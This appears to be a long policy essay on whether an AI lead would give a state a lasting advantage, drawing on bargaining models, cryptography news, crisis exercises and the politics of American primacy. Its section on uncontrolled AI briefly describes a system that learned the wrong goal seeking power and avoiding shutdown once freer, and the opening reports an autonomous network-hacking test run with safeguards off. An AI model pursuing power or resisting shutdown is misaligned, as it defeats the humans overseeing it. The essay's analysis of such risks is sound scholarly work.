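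GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real operation in some ways, since no security team was watching and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict public users, as a government with its own copy presumably would.

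Outside the laboratory, attackers have so far used AI mainly to do familiar things faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026, but none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks partly to cheap open models, which states far behind the leader can also use. But criminals' attacks reveal little about what the best-equipped intelligence services can do, because those services try not to be noticed.

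### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Breaking the encryption that most of the world shares would repeat the Crypto AG operation on a larger scale, without the need to sell anyone a machine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

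The companies had already told the US government. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they do not mention such a request or announce a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether every company complied. It also reports that the companies have not cracked the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

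If he is right, a lead in computing could become a lead in codebreaking. A rival that learned of the same weakness might not have enough chips to exploit it, at least at first.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and three US government offices asked industry to upgrade quickly. If everyone upgrades, the United States will lose much of whatever access the weaknesses could have given it. But American banks, companies and agencies depend on the same encryption as everyone else, whereas Britain could leave Enigma's flaws unfixed because it did not rely on Enigma.

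### Whether AI would make the advantage larger

AI could weaken each of the limits on earlier intelligence advantages. Bletchley Park needed about 9,000 people at its peak, while a leader with enough chips could run thousands of searches for flaws at once. Losing one source would matter less to a leader that had many, so it could act on what it learned more freely than the British did. A rival that changed its ciphers would protect only its future messages. American codebreakers kept decoding 1940s Soviet telegrams until 1980, and the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

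Defenders can search for flaws too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws. If the attacker's AI finds 60 per cent of them and the defender's independently finds and fixes 20 per cent, the attacker can still use 480. If both sides have an AI that finds 90 per cent, the attacker can use only 90, and probably fewer, because similar models tend to find the same flaws.

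But a fix protects only the computers that install it, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders cannot yet let AI act as freely as attackers can. A defender's mistake can shut down the hospital or power station they are protecting, while an attacker who fails can usually try again.

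Replacing encryption takes longer still. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, but the federal deadline for the most important government systems is 2030. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic's AI had also weakened the mathematical case for two of the post-quantum standards, though it did not produce a practical attack. But the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI codebreaking has arrived at a good time, because engineers can still change the replacements before the world depends on them.

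The strongest reason to expect an AI advantage to be brief is that others may soon make the same discoveries independently. Clifford Cocks, a British government mathematician, secretly devised a form of public-key cryptography in 1973, and American academics published the same method four years later. In 2026 two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other. The best Chinese models are about eight months behind, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work sooner.

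An AI lead would therefore probably give a state access to more of its rivals' secrets than Ultra or Crypto AG did, but that access would probably last only months or a few years at a time unless the lead kept growing. It would be most valuable against states that are slow to update their systems, and when the leading state already had the forces to act on what it learned. Because the access could disappear at any time, the leading state would have less reason to wait before acting.

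## Whether a wider gap makes peace safer: bargaining models and exercises

A government that expects to lose its lead or fall behind has a reason to act before that happens. It has no such reason while the gap stays the same. Wohlforth's argument that a wide gap keeps the peace fits the years after 1991, when the gap already existed, but it gives much weaker support for expecting peace while one state is still pulling away. Formal bargaining models treat a stable gap and a widening one separately, and they produce different results for each.

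### Power and the division of benefits

Scholars have long disagreed about whether peace is safer when states are evenly matched or when one is far ahead. A state that grows stronger will probably demand more, and its opponent may refuse the larger demand. Scholars who think a large gap is safer usually argue that the weaker state would be foolish to fight and the stronger one has no need to, but they are assuming that the stronger state's demands stay fixed.

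In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1996) weighed these two effects in a model of two states bargaining over territory. The first state holds a share *q* of the territory and would win a war with probability *p*. Both states know *p*, but neither knows how costly the other would find a war. They exchange offers until one of them accepts or attacks. The first state prefers war to the existing division only if *p* − *c* is greater than *q*, where *c* is its cost of fighting. At most one of the two states can prefer war to the existing division, and the other then decides how much to concede. A smaller concession keeps more territory but makes an attack more likely.

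If each state thinks the other's cost could equally well be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory, the probability of war is

|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

until the difference between *p* and *q* reaches one half, after which the probability stays at a quarter.

| Leader's chance of winning a war | Leader's share of the benefits | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
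| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

War is least likely when each state already has about what it could expect to win by fighting, so neither parity nor preponderance is safe in itself. The ceiling of a quarter depends on the assumed range of costs, but war is still least likely at *p* = *q* whatever the states believe about costs, provided they do not enjoy taking risks. Statistical studies generally did not control for how the states had divided the benefits, which Powell thinks may be why their results contradict each other. Some found parity safer, some found preponderance safer, and one found parity safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance safer in the twentieth.

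Suppose AI raised a leader's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.9 while borders, alliances and trade rules still reflected the old balance. In the model, the probability of war would rise from zero to 0.21, and the leader would attack if its rival conceded too little. The mismatch between power and these arrangements was smaller in 1991, because the Soviet Union had given up eastern Europe before it collapsed.

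The model has only two states, so it cannot show whether other states would form a coalition. It also holds the balance of power constant, so it leaves out the shifts in power that most worry writers on AI.

### When power is about to shift

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) drops that restriction and asks why states would fight even if they knew everything about each other. War destroys things, so there is always some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. If ignorance were the only obstacle to a deal, a state that learned exactly what its opponent wanted would always give it enough to avoid war. But in 1939, British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they grew more confident about his aims in the east.

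States in that position may have a commitment problem. A rising state could promise its rival a generous share in the future in return for peace, but no court or government can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. A rival that foresees this may start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Each values a benefit next period at nine tenths of its value now (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A war now would settle the division for this period and all later ones. A state with half the power can therefore expect 5 from fighting, minus the cost of the war.

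If the declining state waits, the most it can get this period is the whole prize, which the rising state might concede to avoid war. After that it gets only what its reduced power can secure. If its share of power falls to 0.05, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10, or 1.45.

| Share of power falls from 0.5 to | Most it can get by waiting | Cost of war at which it would rather wait |
|---|---|---|
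| 0.45 | 5.05 | Any |
| 0.40 | 4.60 | Above 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | Above 1.75 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | Above 3.55 |

A small decline does not cause war even if fighting destroys nothing, because the rising state can compensate its rival at once, but a collapse to 0.05 is too large to compensate for in one period. The example assumes the stronger state dictates all later terms. In Powell's own version, the declining state makes the offers, so it also keeps whatever a later war would have destroyed. With the same numbers, the declining state would still fight if war destroyed less than about 26 per cent of the prize.

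The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.05 took ten periods, the state would lose 0.045 in each, and the leader could compensate it for each loss even if war cost nothing. But the leader would have to hand over about nine tenths of the prize in the first period, and few governments with a promising new technology would concede that much.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this account does not explain how fighting solves the problem. The example assumes that one war settles everything, but a rival that bombed an AI leader's data centres would leave the engineers, the published research and probably copies of the models. The leader could then rebuild, and the rival would face the same choice again after suffering the losses of a war.

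### What nuclear weapons change

If the two states are patient, the declining one prefers war only when its loss of power exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. The loss must exceed a quarter if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and no loss is large enough if war would destroy half or more.

Nuclear war could do a state far more damage than the thing in dispute is worth. If the declining state puts that damage at 20, twice the value of the entire prize, fighting is worth 5 − 20, or −15, and waiting is worth 1.45. It should therefore accept even a collapse to 0.05. This probably helps explain why the Soviet Union's decline did not end in a war. Its leaders lost an empire, but they kept a nuclear arsenal and had no reason to think anyone would invade Russia.

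Waiting becomes slightly worse than fighting if the state expects the leader to destroy it next period and considers that as bad as a nuclear war. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 20, or −17.

The result also changes if an attack might lead to nuclear war but is not certain to. In this example, if a state faces the fall to 0.05, an attack that would preserve its position if nuclear war were avoided is worth the risk as long as the chance of nuclear war is below about 18 per cent. Nuclear weapons therefore deter an all-out preventive war much more reliably than they deter a cyber-attack that a government expects to stay limited.

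### Before, during and after a decisive advantage

Wohlforth's argument works best for a large, long-standing lead. Other states have adjusted to it, don't expect to lose much more, and can't hope to win a contest for leadership. The argument also seems to hold when the lead changes slowly. China's economy grew from a fifth to three fifths the size of the American economy in eight years, and the United States did not attack it.

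The argument is weakest while a leader is approaching a decisive advantage. The lead is already wide enough that, by Wohlforth's reasoning, opposition should be hopeless, but the rivals can still do great harm and expect to lose that ability. Whether bargaining can keep up may then depend on how smoothly AI adds to military power. Powell discusses a related model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of power. They never fight if each concession shifts the balance only slightly, since they can keep adjusting the terms, but they may fight over a mountain pass that would shift it a great deal at once. Better logistics and cheaper drones would probably strengthen a leader gradually, while the ability to find every missile submarine would be more likely to shift the balance suddenly.

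An advantage to striking first has a similar effect, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

Once a leader can disarm its rivals, they can no longer harm it, so a preventive war by them would be pointless. In that limited sense, there is less danger of a great-power war. But the leader is also no longer restrained by the harm its rivals could do. In the 1996 model, a state that can fight with almost no losses will attack over almost any difference between what it has and what it could take. Its rivals can avoid war by conceding nearly everything. States that accommodated the United States after 1991 kept their independence, but states that accommodated this leader would keep theirs only if it chose to let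 them.

A leader that expected its advantage to be temporary would have a commitment problem of its own. If its share of power were going to fall from 0.95 to 0.5, fighting now would be worth 9.5 and waiting at most 5.5. The United States was in roughly this position in the late 1940s and did not attack, but it had few bombs and expected a long war with heavy losses. A leader that could disarm others would expect a short war with few losses.

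### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise restraint before it had the advantage. By restraint they mean not threatening the survival of other states, even with AI that would make it easy. They call such threats "trampling". They identify two obstacles.

The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to hold the United States to its word today might be trivial later. Governments usually keep promises partly because they will need other states' cooperation again. A state with a decisive advantage might not need that cooperation, and a trillion-dollar fine would mean little to an economy that had grown fiftyfold. In the model, the penalty for breaking the promise must at least equal everything an aggressive leader could gain from doing so.

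The "type shift" problem is that the people in charge change, and so do their aims. A rival might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to either. Let *V* be the rival's loss if the leader tramples it and *c* the cost of a preventive war. The rival holds back only if the probability of being trampled is no greater than

*c* / *V*

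If trampling would be twice as bad as the war, the rival can tolerate a risk of up to 50 per cent, and if it would be ten times as bad, up to 10 per cent. This calculation, like the simpler versions of Powell's model, assumes that a preventive war would remove the threat. If the war might fail, the rival would tolerate a higher risk.

Under the same condition, uncertainty makes an attack less likely. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then trample others. The combined chance of being trampled is 3 per cent. The rival would attack only if it considered being trampled more than 33 times as bad as the war, which is hard to imagine if the war could become nuclear. Patell and Guest therefore think modest reassurance could be enough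 in realistic conditions, though reassuring rivals would be very difficult if they were certain of both the advantage and the intention to use it. Rivals who expected to catch up would need reassurance for only a few years.

In their model, a state cannot prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one. It would spend the same amount and break its promise later. Their more practical proposals would make a sudden attack harder to order or more politically damaging at home. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI models should behave. Both measures are easy to reverse. New oversight rules for AI weapons might also convince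 rivals that such weapons were coming.

The bolder ideas are meant to make the promise self-enforcing. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Or it could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, but rivals would have to be sure that it had not built others without this restriction, and that nobody could trick the weapons into detecting an attack that had not happened.

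*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to prove how the chip has been used, or to block forbidden uses. Rival blocs could each supply one of two redundant processors, so that neither had to trust the other's design. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. That might deter large-scale cheating, but stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, and the leader's AI might advance a long way in that time.

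### Sabotage and riding it out

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, make another proposal, which relies on threats. Under this proposal, states would not make an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because they would expect their rivals to sabotage the project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other.

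The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a bid for dominance, unlike a nuclear attack, looks much like ordinary commercial research until quite late. The threat is also less reliable, since sabotage may fail. For the state whose share of power is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.05, a cyber-attack with an even chance of preserving its position for good is worth making only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 9 per cent, half the earlier figure. If the attack would only delay the leader by a few months, the acceptable risk would be lower still. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr (2026) rejects the idea that great powers should threaten to attack each other over AI, and would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

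Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In Root's version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to prevent the race.

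In Root's model, adding decisive new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Letting the two countries play repeatedly also makes it worse. This is more surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by giving each player a chance to punish cheating, but that chance is of little use if a single success could put the winner beyond punishment. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse of AI or its spread to others.

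In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and prepare countermeasures against a rival's AI-enabled forces, however the technology develops. Their strategy would not try to win the AI race or slow it down. They draw on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

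In the worked example, a state that can withstand its rival's breakthrough might fall from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of 0.05. It would then prefer to wait unless a war cost less than 0.4. This is a strong argument for resilience, and it does not depend on anyone's promises. But if the United States is the leader, American resilience does not reassure the countries falling behind. They would have to protect themselves, for example by hiding more missiles, and the leader would have to let them.

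### How likely a preventive attack is

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme, as the most inclined to expect one, and a RAND group led by Zachary Burdette at the other. That group's 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes six ways AI could cause a major war and explains why it probably won't.

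Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Cyber-attacks might not stop a determined programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity. But governments have risked nuclear war before to prevent an unfavourable shift in power, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan is the most dangerous place for this to happen, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

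They also point out that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles. Two governments could therefore each believe they were ahead and enter a crisis expecting to win. Better information would prevent that mistake, but it would not solve the commitment problem and might worsen it by convincing a sceptical government that its rival was about to pull far ahead.

The reasons for doubt look stronger for now. To attack, a government would have to believe that a decisive advantage was possible, that its rival was close to it, and that an attack would stop the rival without starting a nuclear war. Chinese models lag American ones by eight months, which gives Beijing little reason to think the United States is close to such an advantage. But if AI progressed rapidly, all three beliefs could change within a few months, and a government would have little time to check them.

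### What crisis exercises have found

No state has faced this decision, so researchers ask people to rehearse it. RAND has run a series of exercises on how the United States should prepare for and respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants recommended what the US government should do after an AGI had been developed. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they thought "AGI" meant. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

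The commitment model predicts this of people who expect a large and sudden shift in power. But "more aggressive" responses could include a crash programme at home as well as an attack. The participants were also advising only the American government, so the exercise is little help in predicting what China's leaders would do if China were falling behind.

Participants in an exercise also lose nothing if they recommend risking a war and it goes badly. Exercises can reveal options and misunderstandings that a model leaves out, such as the RAND participants' different ideas of what AGI was, but they cannot give a probability of war. To test the effect of a widening gap, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with comparable teams and change only how fast the leader's advantage grew.

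### When no state controls the AI

All of these calculations assume that the winner of the race would control the AI it built. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three dangers: a country might lose, the race might provoke a war, or a superintelligent AI might escape human control. In the last case, the power gap would be between the AI and everyone else, and the state that built it would have no advantage.

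The danger comes from the way developers train these systems. They reward an AI for behaving well without knowing why it behaves that way, and a system that has learned the wrong goal may behave differently once it has more freedom. An AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so it could seek power without being hostile to people. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon is sceptical of arguments about a superintelligence that nobody can yet describe. Rendall and colleagues reply that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too.

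A wide lead might reduce this danger. Aschenbrenner argued that a country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead for safety work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. The pressure to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level.

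A simplified version shows why. Let a safe win be worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. Suppose that a state which races while its rival pauses is sure to finish first, but with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If two level rivals both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is tempting unless *C* is greater than about 2.3. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning if both pause has no reason to race, however little it fears a catastrophe, because pausing is worth 0.9 and racing at most 0.85.

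The state that is behind may still race, because it can only hope to overtake a cautious leader by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". They find that both states will pause out of self-interest if they fear a catastrophe enough, but concede that there currently seems to be limited room for this. A lead that lets one state slow down could also give the weaker state a reason to start a preventive war, which the model leaves out because its states can only race or pause.

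The risk of losing control of AI also makes promises of restraint less reassuring. A rival might trust the leader's intentions and still fear its incompetence, and no guarantee about sovereignty would help if the leader could not control its own AI. But both sides would suffer from a loss of control, which makes some cooperation easier. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident. For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues suggest that states should share methods for keeping AI under control. The leader would lose little of its advantage by sharing them, unless they also helped its rivals build more capable systems.

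## Whether superior resources alone can sustain an order

A leader that pulled far ahead without a war would still want other states to lend it bases, enforce its sanctions, sell it minerals and adopt its technical standards, year after year. It could force some of this, but forcing all of it would be expensive even for a very rich state. How long its order lasted would depend partly on why weaker states go along with a much stronger one, and scholars of American primacy disagree about that.

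### Two explanations of American primacy

Wohlforth's explanation, that resistance was hopeless, does not depend on anyone thinking American leadership was legitimate. In Noema's *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome*, the historian Niall Ferguson calls the liberal international order an illusion and argues that the United States never stopped exercising power in the classical sense. If they are right, a wider lead would make the leader safer, whatever others thought of its leadership.

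The political scientist John Ikenberry thinks the American-led order lasted largely because the United States restrained itself. His 2001 book *After Victory* argues that a state that has just won a major war can either take all it can or build institutions that limit what it can do later. If it builds them, weaker states have less reason to resist, and it has less to enforce. After 1945, organisations such as NATO gave America's allies a regular chance to argue with Washington and some assurance that it would neither dominate nor abandon them.

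Ikenberry's view overlaps with Wohlforth's more than the debate suggests. In *Strategic Reactions to American Preeminence*, a paper for the US National Intelligence Council, Ikenberry (2003) accepts that nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough to challenge the United States. But he adds that American power did not threaten others enough to provoke one. He predicts that other states would cooperate more if Washington worked through agreed rules, and would loosen their ties and obstruct its policies if it acted alone.

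Martha Finnemore, in a 2009 article on legitimacy and hypocrisy under unipolarity, argues that even an unbeatable state would need consent. Force can destroy things effectively but is poor at building lasting arrangements. A unipole needs legitimacy to build those, and only others can grant it, which gives them some influence over the unipole. They expect it to follow the principles it uses to justify its position. Any court or organisation it sets up to make its power look lawful acquires some authority of its own. If the unipole breaks the rules too openly, it looks hypocritical and others defer to it less.

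Reich and Lebow (2017) argue in *Influence and Hegemony* that material capabilities are only one source of power, and power only one source of influence. In their view, influence varies with the situation and rests as much on social standing as on resources. They criticize Ikenberry for mentioning legitimacy but giving it little weight in his explanations. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines fits their argument. Canada and a network of campaigners promoted it, and more than 160 states joined although the United States did not.

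These explanations are hard to tell apart while a leader is both strong and popular, but they predict different outcomes when consent falls and resources stay the same. Wohlforth's argument suggests that little should change, while Ikenberry and Finnemore would expect other states to refuse more often and the leader to spend more of its resources maintaining the order.

### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq came close to meeting those conditions, because the American material lead was near its peak. The United States and Britain wanted the UN Security Council to authorise the war. Their draft resolution needed nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto, but only four members publicly supported it. France threatened a veto, and Chile and Mexico would not support the draft even though both relied heavily on the American market. The United States and Britain withdrew the draft and invaded anyway.

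Turkey's refusal had the most direct military effect. The United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through the country to open a northern front, and offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 abstentions left the motion just short of the required majority. Ships carrying an American division's equipment had to sail round to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen.

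Other governments publicly opposed the 2003 Iraq war but still helped the United States. Germany let American forces use its airspace and their bases in the country, which German soldiers guarded. Saudi Arabia let American officers direct the air campaign from its territory.

Public opinion fell much further than official cooperation. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States dropped from 61 per cent in 2002 to 25 per cent in March 2003, then recovered to 45 per cent by May. In Turkey it fell from 30 to 12 per cent. Ikenberry thought this hostility could suddenly change governments' policies, and noted that the winners of recent elections in Germany, Brazil and South Korea had all drawn support from opposition to the United States. Yet the South Korean winner, Roh Moo-hyun, later sent about 3,000 troops to Iraq, largely because he wanted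 American cooperation over North Korea.

No coalition of great powers formed against the United States over the Iraq war. In May 2003 the Security Council voted 14 to 0, with Syria absent, to lift sanctions on Iraq and recognise the United States and Britain as occupying powers. France, Germany and Russia all voted in favour. The war supports Wohlforth's claim that other great powers would not combine against the leader.

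The 2003 Iraq War supports Ikenberry on how much help the leader would get. Other governments had paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, but the United States paid nearly all the costs of the Iraq War, which came to more than $800 billion over the following decade. India declined to send a division, and Spain withdrew its troops in 2004 after a change of government. But the comparison exaggerates how much the lack of allied consent cost the United States. The 1991 war was short and protected rich Gulf monarchies, while most of the later money went on fighting an insurgency that more allies might not have prevented. Ikenberry himself missed this cost. In July 2003 he wrote that the United States could bring down regimes cheaply, and that showing this had made it more powerful.

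The refusals are also consistent with both views. Turkey and Chile could say no partly because they did not expect severe punishment, and the United States signed a trade agreement with Chile that June. A harsher leader might have won both votes but caused more resentment later.

### Allies under pressure in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 Washington has pressed its allies much harder. Foreign Affairs' *The AI Divide* (2026) describes how the United States used Europe's reliance on American protection to win trade concessions and to pressure Denmark over Greenland. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports without retaliating, and its trade commissioner said security and Ukraine had been part of the decision. But in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his claim to Greenland, Denmark refused to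 give up the territory. The EU considered retaliation, and Trump dropped the threat within days.

The pressure reached AI in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, as Winter-Levy and two colleagues recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, but later lifted both restrictions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, the Anthropic order covered all foreign nationals, and the company responded by disabling the models worldwide, so American customers lost access too.

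The European Commission responded mildly. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the Commission said the controls should not discriminate. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe a reliable partner and an economic opportunity rather than a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). A government with a good substitute would probably have objected more strongly.

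We cannot safely attribute the trade deal to American resources or the outcome over Greenland to the need for allies' consent. American share prices fell sharply before Trump backed down over Greenland, and members of his own party objected. European governments promised in 2025 to spend much more on defence, as he had demanded, but Russia's war gave them reasons of their own. Ministers also choose their public explanations with an audience in mind. Virkkunen's words could express loyalty or a customer's dependence on its supplier.

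The best test of whether superior resources alone can sustain an order would compare two leaders with the same resources, one restrained and one not. American primacy provides only one leader, and its restraint has depended partly on its position. Ikenberry observes that the United States listened to its allies more during the Cold War, when it needed them against the Soviet Union. NATO both restrained the United States and strengthened it by providing bases, so its effects on consent and on resources cannot be separated. Still, it seems clear that a leader's needs affect how many limits it will accept, and AI could change those needs.

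### What an AI leader would still need

Today's AI industry depends on suppliers in many countries. In an October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt point out that the industry uses minerals from Congo and Indonesia and pays workers in Kenya and the Philippines a few dollars an hour to label training data. Those workers have little leverage, but suppliers of scarcer goods have a lot. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, the United States eased some of its own measures. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes Washington scaling back its threats so that adversaries would not cripple vital parts of the American economy.

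| What the leader needs | Who provides it now | How automation could reduce the need | What would slow this down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and the tools to make them | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands | AI designs them and robots make them at home | Years of manufacturing experience, many specialised suppliers |
| Minerals | China (refined rare earths), Congo, Indonesia | Robotic mines, recycling, new materials | Geology, construction time |
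| Data | Users and low-paid workers worldwide | Models generate and check their own training data | Subjects where only people or experiments can check the answer |
| Military bases | Allies in Europe, Asia and the Gulf | Uncrewed ships and aircraft with longer range | Distance, fuel and repairs |
| Markets | Foreign customers | Domestic firms and the government buy most of the output | Investors who need revenue in the meantime |

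The need for human labelling would probably end first, because ending it requires only better software. Replacing suppliers of chip-making tools and minerals would take longer, because it requires building factories and mines. Markets matter most while companies are still paying for their data centres. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025). Smith had a commercial interest in saying so, but CFR similarly argues that foreign partners may trust American AI less and adopt it more slowly if Washington politicises its relations with the AI companies.

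A simple condition shows how automation could weaken the case for restraint. Suppose the leader wants *N* acts of cooperation a year, and each would cost *m* to obtain by force. If it accepts limits on its own behaviour, it gets a share *a* of them willingly. It also keeps access to goods worth *D* that it could not get otherwise. If the limits cost it *K* a year in forgone gains, accepting them pays as long as

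*K* < *a* × *N* × *m* + *D*

If each of 1,000 acts would cost $1 billion to enforce, other states perform 90 per cent of them willingly, and the irreplaceable goods are worth $200 billion, the right-hand side is $1.1 trillion. A leader would then accept limits that cost it $400 billion. If AI cut the cost of enforcement to $100 million per act and the value of the irreplaceable goods to $50 billion, the right-hand side would fall to $140 billion. The leader would no longer accept the same limits, even if other states were as cooperative as before.

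The condition leaves out motives unrelated to costs. The leader's voters, officials and companies may want it to keep its word, and Finnemore's argument implies that states also want others to recognise their position as rightful. The condition also assumes that money can buy enforcement. Sullivan's data on interventions suggest that a leader could more easily seize a mine than make a hostile population run it, so *m* would fall much further for some acts than for others.

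Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise middle powers to make themselves hard to replace in the leader's supply chain. They sort possible futures by how fast AI progresses and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. In what they call Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and the motive to ration its best models. They think supply-chain leverage is most valuable in the futures that most threaten middle powers. But fast progress could also help the leader replace those suppliers, so a country with such leverage may do better to bargain early.

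### Dependence as a tool of order

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that the United States and China have built "AI empires", which can make other countries dependent without alliances or coercion. Governments run public services on models they cannot inspect, and companies build products on access that the provider could make more expensive or cut off overnight. The three writers compare this dependence with that created by nineteenth-century Britain, whose power came less from its land than from its control of coaling stations, sea passages, telegraph cables and the pound.

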